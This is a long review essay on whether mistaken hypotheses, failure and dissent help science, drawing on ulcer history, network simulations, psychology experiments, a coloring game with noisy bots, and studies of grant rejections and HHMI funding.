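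*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published. Of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", alone or as part of another word, appeared in 145. The search left out other languages and may have missed papers mislabelled in the database. But four out of 162 is so few that Palmer can hardly have been the main reason researchers gave up on bacteria.

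Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly successfully by cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid, and many doctors came to blame stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Researchers who did suspect bacteria also picked the wrong ones. Edward Rosenow, for example, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the infected tissue, but other researchers could not reproduce his results.

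Rosenow's hypothesis looks like a sincere mistake that did harm, because its failure seems to have made researchers doubt that any bacterium caused ulcers. They may have dropped a correct general idea because he had proposed the wrong bacterium, whereas the biochemists who searched for high-energy molecules had clung to a general idea that was wrong.

The history of ulcers is still good evidence that giving up on a hypothesis can do great harm, but it isn't a good example of harm from too much communication. Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find a better example. A misleading study that reaches everybody also reaches the people who can see what is wrong with it, and Palmer cited a paper that contained a warning about his stain.

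### How narrow is the effect?

The other main objection concerns the simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's 2007 simulations with a wider range of settings. In his original setting, it is very hard to tell which method is better, because in 1,000 attempts luck alone typically moves a method's success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference between the two methods.

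When the better method worked 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, a ring of ten scientists was less than 2 percentage points more reliable than a complete network of ten. At 52.5%, the ring had no advantage. Its advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

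The same is true in the example of the five researchers. If the new method works 90% of the time, the chance that the pooled group drops it falls from 21% to about 1 in 30,000. If it works 60% of the time but each researcher tries it 100 times, the chance is a few in a million.

Zollman's effect could still be useful even though it disappears on easy problems, because scientists need the most help with hard ones. But in his original setting, the problem is hard because the two methods are almost equally good, and a community that settles on the worse one loses only one success in every thousand attempts. The effect matters more if the methods differ a lot and data are scarce, as they often are with rare diseases or very expensive experiments. Rosenstock and colleagues did find that the ring's advantage grew when scientists made fewer attempts per round.

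They also never found a setting of this model in which the ring was less reliable, and they accept that a period of diversity is necessary in all the models they discuss. Some experiments with real groups have found a similar benefit from sparse communication in difficult searches. The critics object mainly to the remedy. It would be odd to hide data from scientists when data are scarce, since scientists could share everything and keep testing both methods for longer. A field could also demand more evidence before anyone drops a method.

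Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated scientists who usually use the method with the better record but keep trying the other at a fixed rate. When Rosenstock and colleagues ran this model, the ring outperformed the complete network if scientists tried the other method 5% of the time, but the complete network did better at 35%. Both differences faded as the better method became easier to recognise. Still, the result suggests that a community whose members explore enough has no reason to restrict communication.

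### Other ways to keep a rival method alive

Later simulations have produced transient diversity in many other ways. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* groups together people's reluctance to change their habits, errors in communication, and sparse social networks. Each either widens the range of solutions that a group considers or slows the spread of the current favourite. On problems with many possible solutions, a simulated group whose members each adopt a randomly chosen solution better than their own can outperform a group whose members all adopt the best one available.

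Confirmation bias, the tendency to engage more readily with evidence that fits existing beliefs, is a more surprising example. Gabriel and O'Connor built it into a network model in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024) and found that a moderate amount often helps the group. A biased supporter of the new method pays less attention to a colleague's run of failures, so she goes on testing it. If the bias is too strong, nobody abandons a bad belief, an outcome that *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), a chapter on the same research, describes as long-term polarisation.

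Nobody knows how to give real scientists the right amount of bias, and a mistake could do serious harm. In the abstract of a talk on the LSE website, Zollman says that biased scientists in his model can do better than unbiased ones, but that small changes in the social structure can turn such a community from excellent to abysmal.

A scientist can also disagree strategically, choosing a theory partly because few people are working on it. One simple rule is to divide her confidence in each theory by the natural logarithm of the number of people working on it, then choose the theory with the higher score. Suppose she gives 60% to a theory with 20 researchers and 30% to a theory with three. The scores are 0.20 and 0.27, so she joins the smaller group. Ellie, Fleisher's entomologist, made a similar choice when she took up the neglected theory about moths. If later evidence raises the scientist's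 confidence in the popular theory to 80% and lowers her confidence in the other to 10%, the scores become 0.27 and 0.09, and she should switch to the popular theory.

Science may not need many strategic dissenters, because scientists already disagree for ordinary reasons. They trained in different laboratories, read different papers and trust different colleagues. If strategic dissenters overstate their confidence, colleagues who know that some people do this also have less reason to believe anyone.

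Some other arrangements that work in simulations would be unfair or impractical in real life. If one group of scientists ignores another group's results, the ignored group can end up with more accurate beliefs, because it learns from everyone while the first group wastes time on poor methods. A company gets the same advantage when it reads academic research but hides its own. These are reasons to listen to neglected scientists and to make companies publish.

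A funding body can produce diversity more cheaply by paying a few scientists to test an unpopular method and share what they find. The payment also gives them a reason to test it. Otherwise, each scientist would rather leave the unpromising method to somebody else, because she learns as much from a colleague's results as from her own and avoids spending a year on probable failures. If everyone reasons this way, nobody tests it. The funder should still reduce the money as evidence accumulates, because every test of a worse method takes resources from a better one and, in medicine, gives patients a worse treatment.

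### Choosing experiments at random

In these models, scientists use a method because they think it works. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) simulates more of a scientist's work. Its simulated scientists choose experiments, build theories to account for the results, and learn from one another. Some choose experiments that might confirm a theory, refute it or settle a disagreement, while others choose at random.

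The random experimenters ended up with the best theories. The others often had theories that fit their own data well but misrepresented the world, because they had sampled too little of it. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a blog post about this research, gives the example of a researcher who studies how well people read charts. She could use a hunch to decide which charts to compare, or pick the charts, task and data at random. If she tests only the cases her hunch suggests, she may never see the ones where it fails.

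This simulation is evidence against Augustus De Morgan's view that even wrong hypotheses are better than unguided observation. The comma-free code is a small real example of the problem, since people who believed it had no reason to try Nirenberg's experiment.

However, the simulated scientists have a great advantage over real ones, because somebody has already defined the range of possible experiments, and almost every experiment in that range is informative. A chart researcher is in roughly that position, but a chemist who combined substances at random would mostly produce useless mixtures. Random choice is probably most useful once researchers in a field know what they can vary and how to measure the result.

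The result also doesn't support proposing false hypotheses. Scientists who choose experiments at random aren't relying on any hypothesis, and in the simulation they did better than those who tried to refute theories.

### Working on something that looks wrong

Suppose the five researchers pool their results and find that the new method worked seven times out of 15. Their estimate is 8/17, or 47%, so they drop it. Yet on the same evidence there is a 40% chance that it works more than half the time. A researcher who carries on is using a method she thinks is probably worse, but she has a good chance of being wrong. If she knew it was worse, she would learn nothing by using it, because the only thing to learn about a method in this model is how often it works. Zollman's model has no equivalent of Angluin's teacher, who answers a false guess with a counterexample.

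The simulations therefore support keeping a doubtful hypothesis, but not choosing one known to be false. They support sincere mistakes only indirectly. When a minority's method succeeds in Zollman's model, it does so because it was actually better and only looked worse. Methods that really are worse just use up time, but a community has to tolerate some of them because it can't tell in advance which unpopular method is the good one.

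The simulated scientists in Zollman's model always use the method they currently think is better, so one of them will keep using an unpopular method only if she overrates it. Real scientists don't need to be stubborn in this way, because they can pursue a theory without accepting it.

These models omit one way in which mistakes can be productive. Gamow's wrong code drew others to the right question, but a failed method in Zollman's model never leads scientists to invent a better one. The better method is available from the first round, and they only have to recognise it.

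## Experiments on people and groups given wrong answers

Psychologists can give a wrong idea to some people and not to others and see who does better. Their experiments are mostly short and use problems the experimenter has already solved, but they are still the most direct evidence on how people behave when they start from a false hypothesis.

### Finding out how a machine works

In 1993 David Klahr, Anne Fay and Kevin Dunbar published an experiment in which they taught 64 people to program a simple robot. The participants were university students with technical training, community college students with little, and children in third and sixth grade. The robot had one more command, RPT, which took a number. The experimenters suggested to each person a way it might work, which was always wrong, and asked them to find out how it really worked by writing programs.

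Suppose the program is "forward, turn, fire, RPT 2". There are at least four things the robot might do after the first three steps:

| Possible rule for RPT N | What the robot does next if N is 2 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole program N times | forward, turn, fire, forward, turn, fire |
| Repeat the last step N times | fire, fire |
| Repeat step N once | turn |
| Repeat the last N steps once | turn, fire |

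This program distinguishes all four rules, but a badly chosen one would not. With RPT 1, for example, the robot will fire once more whether the rule is to repeat the last step N times or to repeat the last N steps once.

Most people expect the number to set how many times something happens, so they find the top two rules plausible and the other two implausible. The experimenters varied how plausible both the hint and the true rule were. Adults were much better than children at discovering an implausible rule. The children mostly considered plausible hypotheses and tried a narrow range of programs, with results that were hard to interpret.

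When the hint was plausible, people tended to write programs that would show it at work. When it was implausible, adults tended to think of a rival hypothesis and write a program that would distinguish between the two, whereas the youngest children tended to ignore the hint and try to demonstrate their own idea. An unconvincing wrong hypothesis may therefore do some good by giving a careful person two hypotheses to compare.

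The experiment can't show whether any of the hints saved time, because everybody received one. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, Klahr and Dunbar gave adults no hint. Some of the adults, whom they called Theorists, proposed the correct rule before they had enough evidence to infer it. Others, called Experimenters, proposed it only after collecting enough evidence, partly from programs they had written without a hypothesis in mind. The Theorists needed about half as many programs. This gives some support to guessing early, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups, and the Theorists may just have been better at the task.

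### Looking for the wrong kind of gene

Dunbar then asked people to work out how some genes control others, a harder problem that François Jacob and Jacques Monod had won a Nobel Prize for solving. *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) describes an early version, in which people ran experiments in a simulated laboratory. Dunbar published a fuller account in 1993.

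The problem concerns a bacterium that makes certain enzymes only when a sugar is present. Dunbar first taught people about genes that switch other genes on, but the correct answer was that a controlling gene inhibits the enzyme genes until the sugar arrives. An experimenter can tell whether the controlling gene is an activator or an inhibitor by removing it. Without an activator, the cell will make no enzyme even when there is sugar, whereas without an inhibitor it will make enzyme all the time.

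Everyone began by looking for an activator, but none of the results fit. Many people kept looking. Those who discovered inhibition had usually changed their goal to explaining why cells with a missing gene were making so much enzyme. In a second study, Dunbar changed the problem so that people could find an activator. Once they had found it, they paid more attention to the results it didn't explain and were more likely to discover inhibition as well.

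The simulated laboratory gave accurate results immediately, so these people had better feedback than nearly any scientist. Yet many of them learned nothing from the evidence on the screen that their hypothesis was false, because they were trying to make it work. Good tests are evidently not enough to make a mistake productive, since the person who made it also has to become curious about the result that refuted it.

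### The gorilla in the data

The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher think that any hypothesis, right or wrong, can distract a scientist. In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), they report giving students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla. Some students had to test three hypotheses, for instance that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The others only had to say what they concluded.

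Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis (64%) found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses to test (26%). The first group was therefore about two and a half times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher describe that group as almost five times more likely, but their figure is a ratio of odds.

With so few students, the result is fragile. If one more student without a hypothesis had missed the gorilla, the P value would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculate that the results are about six times as likely if hypotheses distract people as they are if hypotheses make no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore end up only about 86% confident that hypotheses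 distract people.

The students with hypotheses may have missed the gorilla simply because they were busy with three extra questions, none of which required a graph. They also seemed more likely to give up or never start, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, made the more basic objection that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because even a hunch about what might be interesting is a rough hypothesis. They also think the gorilla is a poor stand-in for a discovery, because everyone recognises a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery is something nobody has seen before. They add that a meteorologist loses nothing by missing a cloud that looks like an animal.

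Yanai and Lercher, in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that a hypothesis is an idea someone sets out to test, and that their critics had used the word so broadly that it covered almost any thought. They had used the gorilla only to detect which students plotted the data. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because a student who never plots the data would also miss an outlier or a cluster, which can matter a great deal.

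The two sides also disagreed about a discovery by colleagues of the physiologist Denis Noble, one of the critics. In 1979 these colleagues reported an electric current in the heart that behaved so oddly that they called it the "funny" current. It later turned out to flow through a different kind of channel from the one they had assumed. Yanai and Lercher saw this as a case of data leading to a theory. Felin and colleagues replied in *Data bias* (2021) that the current seemed odd only when compared with a model from 1975. The channel opened and closed almost exactly as the model predicted, but the current did not reverse direction when it should have. If that account is right, the discovery is another example of Wimsatt's template, in which a mostly correct model makes the remaining error visible.

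Felin and colleagues conclude that the remedy for a bad hypothesis is a better one. Dunbar's results suggest that this isn't always easy, since a person absorbed in a bad hypothesis may not look for a better one. Yanai and Lercher's advice to keep exploring a dataset after testing the hypothesis takes little effort and is probably right, though an experiment on 33 students can't establish it. But the advice is about how to use hypotheses, and it doesn't support producing more wrong ones.

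### Learning an answer that somebody already knows

Researchers who test study methods make the most enthusiastic claims for deliberate error. In *The Derring Effect*, the psychologists Wong and Lim (2022) asked people to learn the definitions of scientific terms with the correct definitions in front of them. Some first wrote an answer they knew was wrong. For example, a student learning about osmosis might write that water flows towards the weaker solution, then correct it to the stronger one. Across three experiments, people who made deliberate errors learned more than people who avoided them, particularly if they corrected the errors. The learners thought that making errors was less effective.

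Wong and Lim's *Deliberate Errors Promote Meaningful Learning* reports a similar benefit in two further experiments with 160 people. One possible reason is that a student writing a plausible mistake about osmosis has to notice that the direction of flow matters, which she could overlook if she were copying out the definition.

Other researchers have had mixed results, so the question is still open. *Erring on the side of caution* (2025) describes two independent, preregistered attempts to reproduce the effect. Both gave moderate support to the view that deliberate errors make no difference. The researchers also pointed out that only one research group had shown the effect, always in the same population. Later in 2025 a different group, Qiang, Ma and Li, reported a large benefit. *Improve Learning*, a page for teachers at the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises their study. A week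 after a lesson, students who had invented and corrected plausible errors scored half a standard deviation higher than students who had practised recalling the material, and a full standard deviation higher than those who had reread and underlined it.

The evidence that sincere errors help is stronger. Potts and Shanks (2014), in *The benefit of generating errors during learning*, asked people to guess the meanings of words they had never seen. Nearly every guess was wrong, but people who guessed and then saw the right answer remembered it better than people who had only studied it.

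The educational researcher Manu Kapur built a teaching method, called productive failure, on the same idea. Students try to solve a problem before being taught how, usually fail, and then have a lesson on the standard solution. For instance, a teacher might ask which of two footballers is more consistent. One scored 1, 5, 5, 5 and 9 goals in five seasons, and the other 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9. A student might suggest subtracting the lowest score from the highest, but this gives 8 for both players, although the first has more seasons close to his average. The teacher can use the failure to explain why statisticians prefer the standard deviation, which counts every season and comes to about 2.5 for the first player and 3.6 for the second.

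Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). Students who tried the problem first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who had the lesson first, which places the average student who tried first above about 64% of the other group. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, a later account of this work, adds that the benefit was larger when teachers followed Kapur's design closely.

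Tech & Learning's *Study* reports that second and fifth graders did not get the same advantage from trying first as older students, and that starting with the lesson worked just as well for teaching a procedure, such as how to calculate a standard deviation. Trying first helped students understand why the procedure works and use it on new problems.

Kapur's university, ETH Zurich, also tried the method in a course that about 55% of students usually pass. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), the success rate was 20% higher among students who did these exercises before the main lectures. But the exercises were optional, and the roughly 60% of the class who chose to do them were probably the keener students, so the meta-analysis is much better evidence.

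All these learners had a reliable supply of right answers, which researchers lack. Wong and Lim's students had the answer on the page and knew exactly where their own mistake was. Kapur's students usually didn't find the solution themselves, and they were tested on how well they understood it after the teacher had explained it. Without the lesson, most students would probably have ended up with no solution. Teachers also choose problems for which a typical wrong attempt contains part of the right answer.

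In science too, people who have struggled with a problem may be better prepared to understand the answer when somebody else finds it. Crick, for instance, spent years on wrong genetic codes before he helped Nirenberg's result reach a wider audience. He might have seen the importance of the result anyway, but his failures are very unlikely to have made that harder.

### Dissenters who are wrong

A wrong answer can also help people other than the person who gives it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor gave an answer even further from the truth than the others' answer, people's error rate fell to 9%. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth,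 who studies dissent, says she thinks a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, so one dissenter can free the others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong.

Asch's participants could see the right answer but needed the courage to give it. Nemeth wanted to know whether dissent also helps people find answers they had not thought of. In 1987 she and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters with a three-letter word in capitals, such as NOW, and asked for the first word they noticed. People naturally read it forwards. Some were then told that most of their group had read it backwards, as WON, and others that only one person had. Everyone then made as many words as they could from new strings. Those who thought the majority had read backwards mostly copied that method and read forwards less often. Those who thought only one person had read backwards used forward, backward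 and mixed letter orders, and they found more words.

Nemeth and Kwan's 1985 experiment used a plainly false claim, whereas reading a word backwards is only odd. Participants heard either a majority or a minority call blue slides green, then listed whatever the words "blue" and "green" brought to mind. Those who had heard a minority say it came up with more associations, and more original ones. The false claim therefore had a benefit, but thinking of a less obvious association, such as "jazz" instead of "sky" for "blue", is not the same as solving a problem.

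Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that minorities encouraged people to look at an issue from several sides, while majorities could help with tasks that required focusing on one thing. Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, had people read a problem with one of three solutions and then solve a similarly structured problem. At least one of their results went against Nemeth's theory.

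If dissent helps, a group without any could appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whatever she thinks of it. Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. In one study, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and exchanged arguments with other supposed participants, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. One of them argued for a high figure in identical words, presented either as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate. People who thought they were hearing a devil's advocate responded mainly by thinking of more reasons for their original view.

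In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared how a sincere dissenter and three kinds of devil's advocate affected the number and quality of solutions people produced. The group either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that she agreed with the case she was making, or knew that she disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even an advocate who believed her own case was less useful once everyone knew she had been told to make it. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is playing a part, because nothing they say could change her mind.

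Appointing a devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent. When Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments in 1990, he found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups given only an expert's recommendation.

In the compensation study, the "sincere" arguments were also scripted, so the effect depended on whether people *thought* the dissenter meant them. This slightly supports Dang and Bright, who defend scientists who publish conclusions they don't fully believe. If Bragg had told readers of *Nature* that he was arguing for his neutral pairs just to keep the debate going, Barkla might have taken less trouble to reply. A scientist could avoid this problem by stating her doubts honestly, since colleagues can still argue with someone who gives her idea a 30% chance of being right.

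### A little randomness in a group

The sociologists Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested errors that nobody believed in. They recruited 4,000 people online and put them in networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of their neighbours in the network. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour, and players earned more if the group finished sooner.

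A group can get stuck even if everybody plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Whatever colour Ann chooses, she will clash with someone, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. If Ann switches to orange by mistake, she still clashes with a neighbour, but that neighbour may then be free to turn purple, which removes all the clashes.

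In some games, Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the players with bots, simple programs that changed colour whenever this would reduce clashes with their neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others chose a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots in the positions with the most connections, in those with the fewest, or at random.

| Bots in the best-connected positions | Clashes | Time stuck in clashes that no single player could fix |
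|---|---|---|
| No random choices | Fewer | Longer |
| 10% random choices | Fewer | Shorter |
| 30% random choices | More | Shorter |

Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with three well-connected bots that acted randomly 10% of the time solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. These groups did about as well as groups in which the experimenters had fixed the colours of three positions to match a known solution. The bots also affected people they were not connected to, because the bots' neighbours began to experiment more while players at the edge of the network experimented less.

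None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position clearly helped. If bots made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one would look this good. However, an overall test found differences among the conditions, and in a further experiment with 340 new players who knew they were playing with bots, groups took about as long as in the original. Both results are somewhat reassuring. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) extends the idea to groups with no people in them.

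Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, suggested using the same approach to find how much noise other networks need and where. Anyone applying the result to science would first have to work out how many random choices a field needs and who should make them. Mistakes in the game were also easy to correct. The bots chose again every second and a half, clashes were visible immediately, and a bad colour only wasted time. A scientist who picked projects this way might wait three years to find out that one was a mistake.

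### Which errors helped

The experiments differ in where the wrong answer came from and how quickly anyone could find out that it was wrong.

| Task | Source of the wrong answer | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot command | The experimenter's hint | Immediate and accurate | Adults often recovered from it; children did so less often |
| Gene control | Sincere belief, after training | Immediate and accurate | Many people kept looking for the wrong mechanism |
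| Solving a problem before the lesson | Sincere attempts | The teacher's explanation | Better understanding, by 0.36 of a standard deviation |
| Misstating a known definition | Deliberate error | The answer on the page | Disputed |
| Group discussion | Sincere or assigned dissent | None on who was right | More and better solutions after sincere dissent |
| Colouring game | Random choice | Immediate, but only about neighbours | Faster with 10% randomness in central positions |

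Sincerity mattered in the discussions because a dissenter helps by making other people think, and they think less hard about an argument if they know nobody believes it. It didn't matter in the colouring game because a bot helps by changing colour, which gives its neighbours room to move whatever they believe about its motives. A deliberately wrong hypothesis in science could help in either way. If it is meant to provoke colleagues, it will probably work less well once they know it is deliberate, but nobody needs to believe it if it is meant to produce an informative result, as in a game of Wordle.

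Mistakes wasted little time when feedback was quick and reliable, but people did not always learn from the feedback. The colouring game needed no insight, since a player only had to see a clash and change colour. Participants in Dunbar's gene task had to give up one kind of explanation and invent another, and instant results did not do that for them. Research on a new problem is much more like the gene task than the colouring game.

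None of these experiments directly tests whether people can reach the answer sooner by choosing a hypothesis they believe is false. Wong and Lim's students already had the answer, and the bots had no hypothesis. The robot command would be a good test. One group could start from their own best guess, another from a rule they had been told was false, and a third from no hypothesis, and the experimenter could count how many programs each group needed. The mathematics of learning from counterexamples suggests that the known-false rule would help only if people learned more from testing it than that it was false. They would learn more from a program with RPT 2, because it gives a different result for each of the four rules, but they could run the same program to test their own best guess, which might turn out to be right.

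## What grant and career records show about failure

Laboratory experiments rarely follow people for more than a few weeks, but grant agencies and citation databases hold decades of information about working scientists. Economists have used it to study what happens to them after they fail. Nobody keeps a register of wrong hypotheses, so the available records cover rejected applications, changes of topic, repeated attempts and citations, none of which is the same as being wrong.

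A rejected application may contain a correct idea. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) retells how Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. Capecchi's idea was not a productive mistake, because it was correct.

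Scientists change topics for many reasons, such as a new instrument or a new job. They can also give up a wrong hypothesis without changing topics, as Grijns did in his beriberi research when he stopped looking for a germ and started looking for a nutrient.

Citations measure attention, so by that measure the 2003 report on depression and the serotonin transporter gene would count as a major success, although its finding was probably a false positive. Counting grant applications doesn't show whether someone who applied five times was improving one good idea or trying five bad ones.

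These records therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether sincere errors do more good than harm, and no evidence about hypotheses that scientists chose because they were false.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports scientists rather than projects. It usually appoints them for five years, encourages them to take risks, and lets them drop an approach that isn't working. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. The standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for experiments that the applicant has planned in advance. A scientist who produces few results with the grant will struggle to renew it.

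HHMI tolerates failure, but only for a time. Azoulay and colleagues found that about 15% of its investigators lost their positions at the first review, and 28% of the rest did at the second. The number of papers an investigator had published made no detectable difference to the first decision but clearly affected the second.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and mostly relied on NIH grants. Before appointment, the HHMI scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers that ranked among the most cited 1% for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To account for this difference, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI appointees, after dropping 49 scientists who had no reasonable match. They also compared how much each group's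 output changed after the appointments.

On this comparison, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the top 1% by 97%. The two groups did about equally well for the first few years, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that HHMI investigators also had 35% more flops, which they defined as papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before. They regard this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, one would expect fewer flops.

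This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who publishes more papers will have more flops. The flop figures come from comparisons that weight the prize winners but do not subtract earlier output. By the same methods, HHMI investigators published 25% to 26% more papers and 31% to 37% more flops, so the proportion of their papers that flopped was less than a tenth higher. They also published roughly twice as many papers in the top 1%. They may have taken somewhat more risk, but a group with better people or more money would produce much the same figures.

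The HHMI investigators' choice of topics is better evidence of exploration. After appointment, they changed topics more than the prize winners did, as measured by the overlap in keywords between their new and earlier papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Neither result depends on how much they published.

Selection remains a serious rival explanation, because the HHMI committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. The study can't rule this out, but two facts count against it. Universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply put themselves forward. The two groups' output had also followed similar trends before the appointments, once Azoulay and colleagues had weighted the prize winners.

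Money may also explain some of the difference in results between HHMI investigators and NIH grantees. HHMI's budgets were generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. HHMI investigators also attracted exceptional students. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90.

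HHMI investigators received long appointments, freedom, money and detailed criticism from eminent scientists all at once, so even if this support caused the whole difference, nobody can tell how much the tolerance of failure contributed. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite would work on a larger scale. Azoulay and colleagues share the doubt about scale, partly because expert feedback takes up so much of the experts' time. Their study is decent evidence that very good scientists do better with long and secure support. It doesn't show that the failures were productive, because it doesn't trace any of the hits back to an earlier flop.

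### What happens after a rejection

If failure itself helps people, scientists who are turned down for a grant should sometimes do better than those who get one. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, tested this with NIH applications from 1990 to 2005. Among scientists who had first applied within the previous three years, they compared those who scored just below the funding threshold with those who scored just above it. The two groups were alike beforehand on everything the researchers measured, but the winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

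Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near misses and the winners published about the same number of papers per person, but more of the near misses' papers were hits, in the top 5% for citations in their field and year. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The gap was similar in the five years after that.

Failure may have raised the near misses' hit rate by driving out the weaker scientists. A year after the decision, 11% fewer of the near misses were still active in the NIH system, and the gap was still about 12% in year seven. As a rough calculation, suppose the extra 12% who left would have published as many papers as everyone else but no hits. Removing them from a group with a 13.3% hit rate would raise the rate to 13.3/0.88, or about 15.1%, which would account for almost two thirds of the difference.

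Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter version of this test. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still outperformed the remaining winners. The researchers also compared the near misses with applicants who had scored well above the threshold and had stronger records at the time. The two groups performed about equally over the next ten years, so the near misses' advantage doesn't seem to come from winners becoming complacent.

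A separate analysis used applicants' scores, rather than whether they received the money, to estimate the effect of falling below the line. This helps to remove hidden differences between the groups. By this estimate, near misses received 34% more citations per paper (P = 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05). The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

It is much less clear why the near misses improved. Wang and colleagues checked whether these applicants had taken up more novel work, found better collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution. The near misses were slightly more likely to work on fashionable topics, which might attract citations, but the gap remained after allowing for this. Effort and determination are possible explanations, but the records can't measure them.

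Productive mistakes are unlikely to explain the near misses' later success, because the study's comparison is valid only if the proposals just below the funding line were about as good as those just above it. The near misses had no more reason than the winners to think their hypotheses were wrong. They were rejected, which may have made them work harder or plan better. Wang and colleagues add that nobody should use their results as a reason to put obstacles in young scientists' way, since some of those who fail never come back.

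*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines people who failed more than once. Its main dataset contains 776,721 NIH applications by 139,091 scientists. It also covers start-up companies and terrorist attacks, where an attack that killed nobody counts as a failure.

They explain the results with a simple model. Each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and each part has a score between 0 and 1. The applicant looks back at her last *k* attempts and finds the best version of each part. If its score is *x*, she writes a new version with probability

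(1 − x)^α

and otherwise reuses the old one. A new version gets a random score, so it may be worse. The number α controls how willing she is to leave a good part alone.

Suppose α is 1 and the best version of her budget scores 0.9. She has a 10% chance of rewriting it, and a new version has a 90% chance of being worse. If she remembers only her last attempt, she has a 9% chance of losing the good budget each time. Remembering two attempts reduces that chance to below 1%, because she would have to write a worse budget twice in a row.

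In the model, applicants keep improving only if the number of past attempts they remember, k, is above a threshold of 1/α. Each attempt then takes less time than the last because they have less to rewrite. Applicants below the threshold lose good parts too quickly and soon stop improving, so two people near it can start out almost the same and end up with very different results. Remembering one more attempt than the threshold, rounded up, gives the same rate of improvement as remembering every past failure.

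The grant records fit this picture. The time between failed applications shrank for scientists who eventually won a grant, but not for those who never did. Yin and colleagues could see this difference by the second failure, although the two groups' first applications had scored about the same. The successful scientists' scores also rose between their first and second attempts, but the evidence for that rise was weak among NIH applicants (P = 0.09). Both groups had failed about the same number of times in a row, so the winners did not succeed by making more attempts.

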